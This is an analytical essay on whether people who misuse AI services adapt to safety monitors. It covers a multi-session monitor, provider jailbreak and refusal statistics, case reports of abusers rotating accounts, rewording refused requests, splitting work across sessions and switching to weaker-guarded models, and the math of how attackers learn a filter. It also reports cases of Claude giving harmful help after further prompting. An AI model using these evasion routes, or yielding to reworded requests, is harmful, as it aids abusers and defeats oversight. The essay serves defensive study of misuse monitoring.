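Attacks on an AI service are probably much rarer. In the invented example from the first section, 100 of 10 million sessions were abusive. Even if all 100 abusers had designed their requests to fool a 95% accurate monitor, the acceptable loss would be less than a thousandth of a percentage point. It rises to almost one point if missing an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The result therefore depends almost entirely on $k$, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge can be very large. A lender can often recover a mistaken loan through the courts, but not from a fraudster who has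 moved the money to an uncooperative country.

They recommend that most companies look for cheaper protection first, such as requiring a credit card to sign up. Their main exception is a detector that attackers can examine for as long as they like. People who studied a copy of the antivirus product Cylance found text that it associated with harmless programs and got malware past it by adding this text, much as spammers add innocent words to spam.

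### A monitor that assumes a fixed attacker

The assumption appears in current work. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) presents a stateful monitor of the same name for AI services. The monitor is meant to find people who collect the parts of something harmful in separate sessions, none of which looks alarming alone.

Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. A phishing attack, for instance, might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting the page. After each session, a language model reads only the AI's answers and marks which of the listed capabilities they supplied. Isak and Dressman left out the user's requests because a user can easily invent an innocent reason for a request, but the finished product is harder to disguise.

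The marks for session $j$ form a list of zeros and ones, $v_j$. Magnet combines a user's sessions with a logical OR,

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_m,$$

so a capability counts as acquired if any session supplied it. Magnet flags the user when $V$ contains a large enough share of what some attack requires, and the operator sets that share. Repeated or unrelated sessions do not change $V$, and nothing ever leaves it.

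Isak and Dressman tested the monitor on two kinds of attack, phishing kits and home-made incendiary devices. The 336 scenarios included failed attack attempts and real conversations from a public ChatGPT collection. They compared Magnet with a detector that judges each session separately and one that picks a user's 20 most suspicious messages and judges them together. All three used the same language model.

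| Detector | Share of flags that were correct | Share of attacks caught | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Combining sessions clearly helps. Magnet's lead over the 20-message detector is much less certain, because it comes to only about five attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks. The same assumption implies about six false flags among 168 innocent scenarios, or 3.6%. At that rate, only about one flag in 4,800 would be correct on a service where one user in 100,000 is abusive. The false-flag rate might be lower on live traffic, since ordinary chats are easier to tell from successful attacks than failed attacks are. But it might rise over time, because $V$ never shrinks. A web developer who builds login forms, writes email templates and sets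 up hosting could eventually collect everything on the phishing list.

In another test, the attacker flooded the history with copies of a single session. With 25 copies, the share of attacks caught by the 20-message detector fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies crowded out other evidence. Magnet's share fell from 73% to 66%. The attacker in this test adapted to the rival detector rather than to Magnet, since the copies exploit the 20-message limit, which Magnet doesn't have.

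Otherwise the attacks were fixed and did not change in response to Magnet. Isak and Dressman say they assume a non-adaptive attacker who keeps to one user ID, and they name the obvious countermeasure, using several accounts. Magnet also recognises only attacks whose parts the experts have listed. Its attackers have therefore adapted to monitors that judge one session at a time but not to Magnet itself, and any new detector looks good against attackers who are still avoiding the previous one.

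### What providers' figures measure

OpenAI's figures for its Astra model show how much depends on the choice of attacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count refusals by the model itself, not flags by the request classifiers around it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test, both on the model without those classifiers. One uses a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had no part in Astra's training. OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models and therefore expected those models to do worse. So Astra's advantage on this set may be partly because the prompts weren't designed to defeat it.

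In the second test, the attackers read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. If each attempt had an independent chance $q$ of success, the model would pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. A model that refuses 91.5% of the time would then pass a ten-attempt test only 41% of the time, so an unskilled abuser could benefit just by persisting. Astra did better than earlier models in this test too, which is stronger evidence of real improvement than the fixed set provides.

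The card also gives refusal rates for biology, measured on synthetic prompts, prompts from testers and real usage. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%. The two models differ in many ways, but supporters of the fourth view worry about this kind of trade-off. The test prompts were harder than normal traffic, so 2.2% is not the share of ordinary users who run into a refusal.

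Anthropic reports changes in its classifiers' false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model by about 85%. That figure does not measure how much abuse the updated classifiers still catch. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also says that it chose a wide safety margin and that the classifiers still block some harmless uses.

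In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) guessed that something like 5% of a user's ordinary queries set off Fable 5's safeguards. Even a tenth of that rate would be far too high for a monitor that bans people. A fallback harms an innocent user much less than a ban, so the provider can accept more false flags and be less certain about the attacker.

None of these figures measures the share of real abuse that a provider's request classifier catches. A high score on fixed attacks suggests that the classifier or model will stop people who copy known methods. The score is a poor guide to whether it will stop people who change their methods, as the adaptive attacks on the Gemini probes showed.

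### Abusers stopped and harm prevented

Even if most abusers are fixed, a detector built for them can miss most of the harm if the few who adapt cause most of it. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a service and 50 of them adapt. Detector A catches 90% of the fixed abusers and 10% of the adaptive ones. Detector B, hardened against evasion, catches 80% of the fixed abusers and 50% of the adaptive ones, with the same number of false flags. A catches more abusers in total, 860 compared with 785, but it catches only 5 of the 50 who adapt, while B catches 25.

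To find the harm prevented, let $a$ be the share of abusers who adapt and $h$ the harm that one of them does, relative to a fixed abuser. If the detector catches a share $r_f$ of the fixed abusers and $r_a$ of the adaptive ones, it prevents

$$\frac{(1-a)\,r_f + a\,h\,r_a}{(1-a) + a\,h}$$

of the total harm.

| Harm done by one adaptive abuser | Harm prevented by A | Harm prevented by B |
|---|---|---|
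| Same as a fixed abuser | 86% | 79% |
| 10 times as much | 62% | 70% |
| 100 times as much | 23% | 55% |

Detector B prevents more harm than detector A when an adaptive abuser does more than 4.75 times as much damage as a fixed one. A provider that judged the detectors by how many accounts they caught would choose A in every row.

For spam and crude scams, the harm probably comes from large numbers of similar attempts, and A may well be the better choice. The case for A is weaker for severe harm. In its threat model for biological weapons, OpenAI is less worried about a single answer that slips through, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with several steps. If that is right, the people who could do the most damage are the ones who keep going after a refusal. OpenAI's cybersecurity threat model includes repeated attempts and work spread over several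 accounts, so it does not rely on a fixed attacker.

Attackers may also come to need less skill. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that the expensive part of evasion was building a tool to produce varied attacks with no obvious features in common. AI models that write software make such tools cheaper to build, and OpenAI's attacker models already search for jailbreaks automatically.

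A provider can use different detectors for different users. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse more kinds of cybersecurity request and lets its monitoring use more context. This limits the loss of accuracy to a small group, but it only works against adaptive abusers whose accounts have already attracted attention.

### Data that would settle it

A provider cannot measure missed abuse by counting flags. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a detector's decisions by hand, which works for common errors but not for very rare ones. In the example from the first section, the monitor missed ten abusive sessions among the almost 10 million it did not flag. A random check of 10,000 of those unflagged sessions would have about a 1% chance of finding even one of the ten. If the check found none, the number of missed abusive sessions could still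 be as high as 3,000 at the 95% confidence level.

Starting from the harm would be more informative. A provider could collect attacks that victims, police or other companies had discovered without its help, estimate the damage from each, and trace which accounts had contributed. It would then check whether the monitor had flagged those accounts before the damage occurred, and calculate the share of cases caught, both unweighted and weighted by damage. Similar shares would support the fourth view, while a much lower weighted share would mean that the monitor was missing the more damaging attacks. The sample would still leave out attackers whom nobody had noticed, and the provider would have to trace the accounts before it deleted their records.

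The provider could also keep an unchanged copy of the detector and run it, without acting on its verdicts, on cases from outside sources in later months. If abusers are fixed, the copy should keep catching about the same share of cases and of damage. A fall could come from natural drift or from adaptation. To separate the two, the provider could run a second detector, trained on the same old cases but with different features, and never used on live traffic. Natural drift should affect both detectors, whereas people who had learned to avoid the live detector should mainly get past its unchanged copy.

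## Do people who misuse AI services change tactics after a flag?

Some abusers do change tactics. Providers have published cases in which they came back within days of a ban, reworded refused requests, or took the same work to another company's model. But no provider has published how many of the people it flags respond in these ways, and whether the fixed-attacker view is right depends on that number.

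A flag may lead to a refusal, a warning or a ban. The abuser can then respond in five ways, some of which look alike to the provider.

| Response | What the provider sees afterwards | What it means for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Nothing | The flag worked |
| Returning unchanged | The same kind of request from the same account | The classifier still works |
| Returning under a new account | The same kind of request from an apparent stranger | The classifier still works, but the ban did not last |
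| Changing the requests | Requests that look more innocent | The classifier may miss them |
| Moving to another model | Often nothing | The flag protected only one model |

A fixed attacker would stop or return unchanged. The other three responses are adaptation, although opening a new account changes only the account's features. If the requests stay the same, the attacker is still fixed for a classifier that uses only requests.

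### New accounts

The largest published case involves illicit distillation, the covert, unauthorised and large-scale collection of a model's answers to train another model. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, collected Claude's answers through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

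The speed of the move suggests that Alibaba had the second pool ready before the ban. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese developers, so Alibaba probably relied on a service that supplies accounts to several customers. Keeping spare accounts makes sense for anyone who expects a ban, because the ban then changes only which accounts are in use. Anthropic does not report the traffic just before and after the ban, so outsiders cannot tell how much collection Alibaba lost. Anthropic also made the attribution itself, and Alibaba is a competitor.

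A biology case has a clearer sequence of events. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and such research can also help develop vaccines. The case is still good evidence of how an operator with customers to serve responds to a ban.

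People who switch accounts may not change anything else. One person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. Each time, a program requested the same batch of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. The person generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories this way, or about 100 batches. Anthropic expected this person to open more accounts after the ban, so it built a detector around the pattern of requests. The detector will work as long as the requests keep that pattern.

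Sometimes a reseller adapts on behalf of the people making the requests. A reseller network passes its customers' requests to an AI model through accounts it controls. Anthropic traced the logins of one reseller's account to proxies (intermediary servers) that a banned account farm had also used. This suggests that the people behind the farm had resumed operating, although two separate businesses could have rented the same proxies. More than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through this account within days. One of them drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The customers may never have heard of the ban, and they could continue as before because the reseller dealt with bans for them.

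Other groups prepare for bans before they are banned. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two groups that Google links to China. One tried to use software that opens premium AI accounts automatically, and the other, which Google calls UNC5673, pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the May edition, UNC5673 overlaps with Temp.HEX, a Chinese group whose accounts and other assets Google had reported disabling in the February edition. It is unclear whether the pooling was a response to that action, because overlapping groups are not necessarily the same people and Google does not say when the pooling began.

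OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise reports the return ("recidivism") of an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. The operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

### Changed requests

A user who gets a refusal knows at once that something went wrong and can try again in the same conversation. Most of the evidence that abusers change their requests therefore comes from refusals, not bans.

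Anthropic describes several cases in which Claude refused some of a user's requests. A Turkish company was building an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, and when Claude refused some of the work, the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. A police academy student in China asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but was less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces.

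These users changed how they asked but kept the same aim, like the spammer in the first view, who disguises an email that still has to sell something. But an abuser who disguises a request may also get less than they wanted. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist settled for a version that relied on anonymous sources. A count of successful evasions would include this case, although the refusal probably made the result less dangerous.

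The most systematic example comes from an AI developer that Anthropic does not name. To extract Claude's reasoning, the working the model does before it answers, the developer sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different method. Claude rejected the vast majority. The developer then ran a larger campaign with the methods that had worked. This developer had to find what worked by trial and error, unlike the spammer in the main test by Dalvi and colleagues, who knew the filter and could compute the best disguise.

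Other abusers may have disguised their work from the start. A weapons-development group in Yemen divided its work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the report does not make clear whether the group began dividing its work before or after the first refusal, so the tactic may not have been a response to a flag.

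### Other models

Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that uses the name Z.ai abroad, changed both accounts and models. Over ten days, it rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to collect the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. In a later campaign, it tried to get answers to cybersecurity problems from Anthropic's Fable model. Fable's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually stopped using the model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

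This is unusually good evidence, because Anthropic knew what Zhipu did next and why. The rotation through 273 accounts is weaker evidence, since Anthropic does not report how many it had banned before Zhipu moved on. The switch also shows that a provider can push abuse from one part of its own service to another, so anyone who monitored only Fable would have concluded that the abuser had stopped.

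The biology platform went further by sorting requests before they reached Claude. Its developer had already built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, the developer changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and tested new versions to check that prohibited requests did not reach Claude. If this worked as intended, Anthropic's classifier would have recorded fewer dangerous requests even though the research continued. Claude still gave editorial help with some of the results.

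In another case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic concludes that its safeguards confined the work to these models and so limited how much help the researcher got. That may well be right, but the report describes no failed attempt on a stronger model, and the researcher could also have chosen the weaker ones for their price or out of habit.

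OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who responded to a refusal in several ways. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user paused. At the end of the month, the same account asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

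After the refusal, the user stopped for about two weeks, did the planning some other way, and returned on the same account with a request that looked more harmless. A study that allowed only one response per person would leave out most of this. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese models that the authorities ran on their own computers, where no provider can flag anything, but OpenAI could not confirm that claim. The refusal may have delayed the operation, but OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user told ChatGPT.

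Using several models is not by itself a sign of evasion. Another operation in the same report, probably run from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts for Google's Gemini, perhaps because the operators preferred Gemini's pictures. A change of model counts as adaptation only if it follows a refusal or a ban, or at least the expectation of one.

Abusers also cannot always find a good substitute. An underground service called Xanthorox advertised its own privately hosted AI for cybercrime, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on commercial products, including Gemini, and disabled the accounts involved. According to Google, criminals have struggled to build their own models. If the substitutes are poor, stronger safeguards at every leading provider could prevent a good deal of misuse. Much of the misuse will probably move to other providers if only one does so, as card fraud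 moves between channels.

### Stopping and returning unchanged

The published cases contain very little about abusers who stopped. Google's February edition names several groups and reports that the company disabled their assets, without describing what happened afterwards. It also describes a distillation campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, which Google's systems recognised as it happened. Google reports that it lowered the risk, but not whether the campaign ended, moved elsewhere or resumed in another form.

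One of the groups, UNC795, may have returned to Gemini without changing tactics. It used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research for break-ins. Its activity triggered safety systems, and Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create prohibited tools. Its return despite refusals is consistent with unchanged tactics, but Google Threat Intelligence Group does not say whether its requests changed between refusals. The group may also have used Gemini largely for ordinary programming help, which would give it a good reason to return whatever Gemini refused.

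Even when an abuser disappears for good, the provider's records don't show whether they were deterred or had finished the job. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's part in the design work, but the platform was already in use and ran on local models, so the surveillance could continue.

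### Evading other people's detectors

Some of the adaptation in these reports is a response to antivirus products, not to AI providers' monitors. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used AI agents to check whether antivirus products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt and retested the malware until it passed.

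The group behaved like a textbook adaptive attacker, but it was adapting to the antivirus software on its victims' computers, so the case does not show that it changed its behaviour after a flag from Anthropic. At most, it suggests that the group had the skill and patience to do so. The case also shows that attackers can adapt with less human labour by giving AI agents work that programmers once had to do.

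Influence operations similarly have to get past social networks. The Chinese user's own reports claimed that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI still found similar posts in November with a more natural version of the Japanese hashtag, probably changed to improve the campaign rather than in response to the removals. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked for code to automate logins and manage activity across several social networks. They also had ChatGPT edit work reports that revealed how they thought about operational security. This clearly shows that they planned to avoid detection, but not that they changed tactics after a flag from OpenAI.

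### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger set of cases. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions by users of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only some of the accounts banned for that reason, choosing those whose records had enough detail to classify what each user had done under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

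They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat posed by the user, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. Because these parts are added instead of multiplied, an account with working malware and no known victim can still score highly. The score measures how much a case should worry defenders and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

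The share of the accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16, but the mix of techniques changed somewhat. Searching a system for user accounts became 8.9% more common and developing attack tools became 12% less common, which suggests that more users wanted help inside networks they had already entered.

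The study records what each account did before its ban and compares earlier accounts with later ones. It does not follow people over time, so it does not show how anyone responded to a flag. The average risk can rise without any abuser changing tactics if more dangerous people start using Claude or if newer models are more useful for attacks. Guru and colleagues add that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

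The effect of detection would have to be large to explain the whole increase. The odds that an account in the sample was at medium risk or higher rose from

$$\frac{0.335}{0.665} \approx 0.50 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{0.561}{0.439} \approx 1.28.$$

If the mix of abusers had stayed the same, a riskier account's chance of entering the sample would have had to grow about two and a half times as much as a low-risk account's to produce the increase, so some of the increase is probably real. But abusers who had learned to avoid Anthropic's monitor would more likely have lowered the figures, because they would have looked less risky or escaped the ban and never entered the sample.

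The study found "defense evasion" in 84.4% of the accounts. The catalogue uses that term for hiding from the victim's security software, the kind of thing the Russian group did, so the figure doesn't measure how many users tried to hide from Anthropic.

### How cases reach the public

A more basic problem with the case reports is that providers choose what to publish, and Anthropic, for one, picks its most notable cases. An abuser who returns after a ban gives investigators more to study and write about than one who is not seen again, and so makes a more notable case.

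Let $q$ be the share of flagged abusers who return, and suppose a provider is $k$ times as likely to publish a case if the abuser returned. Then the share of published cases with a return is

$$\frac{qk}{qk + 1 - q}.$$

Suppose 10% of flagged abusers return, and their cases are $k = 30$ times as likely to be published as those of abusers who don't. Returns then make up 77% of the published cases. A reader of the reports could easily conclude that most abusers return, although 90% in this example do not. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

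The reports could just as easily undercount the people who change tactics. An abuser who returns without being recognised does not appear in them, and seems to have stopped in the provider's records. The people who are best at evading detection are therefore the least likely to become case studies. As a result, the reports establish neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many people adapt.

A provider can watch a user reword a request, but usually can't tell when the user has gone to a competitor. In one case in Kenya, Anthropic found an account that produced political posts in batches of exactly 50, but only after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. It is still unclear from the published report whether the operator came to Claude because of a ban at OpenAI or had used both services all along.

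In these cases, most of the abusers who clearly responded to a ban or a safeguard were organisations or businesses, such as Alibaba, Zhipu and the operator of the biology platform. They had money, staff or customers, and continued access was worth a lot to them. There is much less evidence about individuals who try a scam or a piece of malware once or twice. The fourth view could therefore hold for most abusers but not for those who cause much of the harm. Even if adaptation is rare elsewhere, a provider would be unwise to assume that attackers won't change tactics in distillation or the most dangerous biology.

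### Following every flagged abuser

To measure how common adaptation is, a provider would have to start with everyone it flags, or a random sample of them, and record what each one does next. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search turned up unremarkable cases because it started from a defined group instead of a list of notable cases, but it did not follow people after a flag.

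A cohort study would show how people respond to a flag. It might include everyone flagged for the first time in a given month, whether they received a refusal, a warning or a ban. Reviewers would first remove the false flags, since innocent users who rephrase a question would otherwise count as adaptive abusers. The provider would then follow the rest for perhaps six months and record each change in their behavior with its date, because one person can pause, reword a request and change models within a few weeks.

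The study would have to count people or organisations, not accounts. In the Alibaba case, counting accounts might give nearly 5,000 successes if none of the banned accounts ever worked again, but counting organisations would give one failure. The study should also break down the results by type and severity of harm, or the results for a large number of spammers could obscure those for a few dangerous groups.

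Nor could the provider rely on its ordinary monitor to measure the outcome, since anyone who learned to evade it would count as having stopped. It would need other evidence that a new account belonged to an old abuser, such as the identity checks that Anthropic now requires of some suspicious accounts. It could then estimate how many returns this evidence misses by paying testers to come back after a ban, as the hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues does. If the provider bans $N$ abusers, recognises $n$ of them on new accounts, and recognises a share $s$ of the returning testers, the estimated share who return is

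$$\frac{n}{sN}.$$

Suppose the provider bans 1,000 abusers and later recognises 120 of them returning. If it recognises 20 of 50 returning testers, $s$ is 40% and the estimate is 300 returns, or 30% of those banned. With so few testers, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 220 to 450. The estimate would also be too low if real abusers hid their identities better than the testers did.

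People change their behaviour for other reasons too, so the study would need a comparison group. One option is to compare abusers who scored just above the threshold for a flag with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar, except that only the first was refused or warned. If both changed their requests equally often over the following weeks, the flag was probably not the reason. Reviewers would have to confirm later that the people below the threshold were also abusers. This design would be acceptable for spam but not for weapons research, where a provider could not knowingly let abuse continue for the sake of a comparison.

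Finally, the provider would need help from its competitors to learn whether a user had stopped misusing AI or moved to another service. Several companies could give an outside body coded identifiers of the people they had banned, and that body could report how many appeared at another company and in what order. This would still miss anyone who used new details at each company or ran a model privately. Finding enough cases should be easier, since Anthropic alone bans millions of accounts in half a year, though many of these may belong to the same few operators.

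## What does each side learn from a flag?

An abuser who wants to get past a monitor has to find out what it flags. The provider has to learn too, because it knows only about abuse that somebody has discovered. How much each side learns depends largely on what the provider does after a flag.

### Learning a filter from its verdicts

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume, as Dalvi and colleagues did, that the attacker already knows the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can send more to see which ones pass. The attacker only needs a message that passes and stays as close as possible to the ideal sales pitch, not a full copy of the filter.

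Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the filter blocks message $x$ and 0 if it passes it, and let $a(x)$ be the cost to the attacker of sending $x$ instead of the ideal message. The best the attacker can do is

$$\min_{x\,:\,c(x)=0} a(x).$$

Lowd and Meek call a type of filter learnable if the attacker can always find a message with this minimum cost in a number of tries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. With 100 possible words, for example, that could mean $100^2$, or 10,000, tries, whereas trying every combination of words would take $2^{100}$. A filter is $k$-learnable if the attacker can always get within $k$ times the minimum cost.

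Their main results concern linear classifiers such as naive Bayes, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous and the cost of changing each one is proportional to the change, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. The minimum-cost disguise then changes only one feature, the one that lowers the score most per unit of cost.

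Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, are harder. Working out whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can still always find a disguise efficiently that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, without understanding most of the filter.

This is not true of every filter. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes only two messages, so an attacker who knows one can find the other only by luck or an impossibly long search. But that filter would block nearly all legitimate mail. A practical detector has to pass a huge variety of innocent cases, so an attacker has many more passing cases to find.

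To test the theory, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated attacker could change which words appeared in a spam email, using one of three word lists. It ran 1,000 trials with each list against each filter.

| Words available | Filter | Median number of changes | Median cost, relative to the minimum | Median number of test messages |
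|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

Even the worst disguise needed only 50% more changes than the minimum. These figures exclude the trials in which the attacker never got started, 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the other filter. Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could probably overcome that problem.

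Nine thousand test messages are a lot for a person but not for a program, and Lowd and Meek did not try to keep the number low. The unnamed AI developer that tried to extract Claude's reasoning sent a similar number of test requests, though the two tasks are too different for a close comparison. The spam filters stayed the same throughout each trial, and Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing how to beat a filter would remain useful if the operator retrained it often.

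### Why card thieves learn more slowly

A spammer can open a test account to see which messages arrive, but a card thief has no such account, and Lunghi and colleagues list several other obstacles. Each test requires a stolen card, which costs money and which the issuer may block. The result can come late, because a payment that goes through may still lead to a block after investigators review it. The detector's score depends on the card's earlier payments, so the same purchase may pass on one card and fail on another. The thief can't see some of the features the detector uses, such as the amount of recent fraud at the same payment terminal. The issuer also keeps updating the detector, so old results become less useful while the thief waits for new ones.

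The number of cards matters most, because a thief with an unlimited supply could get around several of the other obstacles. They could use each card once, ignore any later block, and learn quickly enough to finish before the next update.

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the hidden features help. Their simulated thief learned by trial and error against two detectors, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and a neural network. Before the attack, the detectors caught 82% and 81% of the fraud in a synthetic dataset. The table gives the share of fraudulent payments that passed.

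| Detector | What the thief controls | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Every feature | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest | Everything except card and terminal history | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network | Every feature | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network | Everything except card and terminal history | 80% | 93% | 97% |

Hiding the history almost stopped the thief from learning to beat the random forest, but gave the neural network no protection. An issuer that had compared the two detectors only on ordinary fraud would not have seen this difference. The random forest was also less secure on a set of real card payments, where 64–69% of the first 4,000 attempts passed even though the thief could not control three quarters of the features. The experiment did give the thief one unrealistic advantage, which was an immediate verdict on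 every payment with no wait for an investigator.

### What an AI provider gives away

An abuser of an AI service faces fewer of these obstacles, at least at the stage where a classifier checks each request. Account review is more like card fraud detection.

| Obstacle for a card thief | Classifier that checks each request | Review of the whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Each test puts a card at risk | Weak, since one account allows many requests | Stronger, since repeated flags can lead to a ban |
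| The result comes late | Absent when the refusal is immediate | Present |
| The score depends on history | Mostly absent | Present |
| Some features are invisible | Partly present, since the user writes the request but can't see the model's internal numbers | Present, especially if the provider uses evidence from other accounts |
| The detector changes | Depends on how often the provider updates it | Depends on how often the provider updates it |

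Providers often explain a refusal, mainly for the sake of innocent users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code that identifies the cybersecurity policy as the reason. If an allowed request fails an extra check, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* recommends trying again with a narrower scope and without unnecessary detail. The advice is sensible for a researcher, but an abuser can read it too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* promises a notice whenever a flag makes Claude switch to a less capable model.

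Even an immediate notice can be ambiguous. Anthropic's classifiers also check files, search results and Claude's memory, so the user may not have written whatever caused the flag. Anthropic is also working to factor in how much it trusts each account. The same request might then pass on one account and fail on another, which would make a misuser's test results less reliable, as they are for card thieves.

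Payment companies say less. Stripe, a payment processor, tells merchants to present a decline for suspected fraud as a generic decline and to give the customer no further detail.

An abuser also learns less from a late penalty. An abuser who loses access after sending 200 requests gets one verdict on the whole batch instead of 200 separate ones, although the notice may narrow down the reason. OpenAI normally limits access to its cybersecurity models this way, after suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. But for organisations with zero data retention, whose requests it does not store, OpenAI may also reject individual requests. An abuser in such an organisation can therefore learn faster, while OpenAI has less evidence to review later.

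### How far persistence goes

An abuser who learns nothing from a refusal can still benefit from trying again. If the monitor catches each attempt with probability $d$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes is

$$1 - d^k.$$

| Share of attempts caught | One attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 88% | over 99% |
| 95% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
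| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

A monitor that catches 95% of attempts will probably miss at least one of 20. One miss may be enough for an abuser who wants a single dangerous answer, but a long project needs many successes or a method that keeps working.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Twenty versions of the same question have a lot in common, so a classifier that catches one will probably catch most of the others. In the extreme case, the monitor catches every version of 95% of harmful questions and no version of the other 5%. It still catches 95% of attempts on average, but the chance of success after 20 attempts is only 5%, compared with 64% if the attempts were independent. Less extreme differences between questions have a smaller effect. If the monitor catches 99% of attempts at half of the questions and 91% at the other half, the chance of success after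 20 attempts is 52%.

Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose the abuser uses each refusal to improve the next attempt, and the catch rate falls by one percentage point each time, from 95% on the first attempt to 76% on the twentieth. The chance that at least one of the twenty attempts passes is then 96%.

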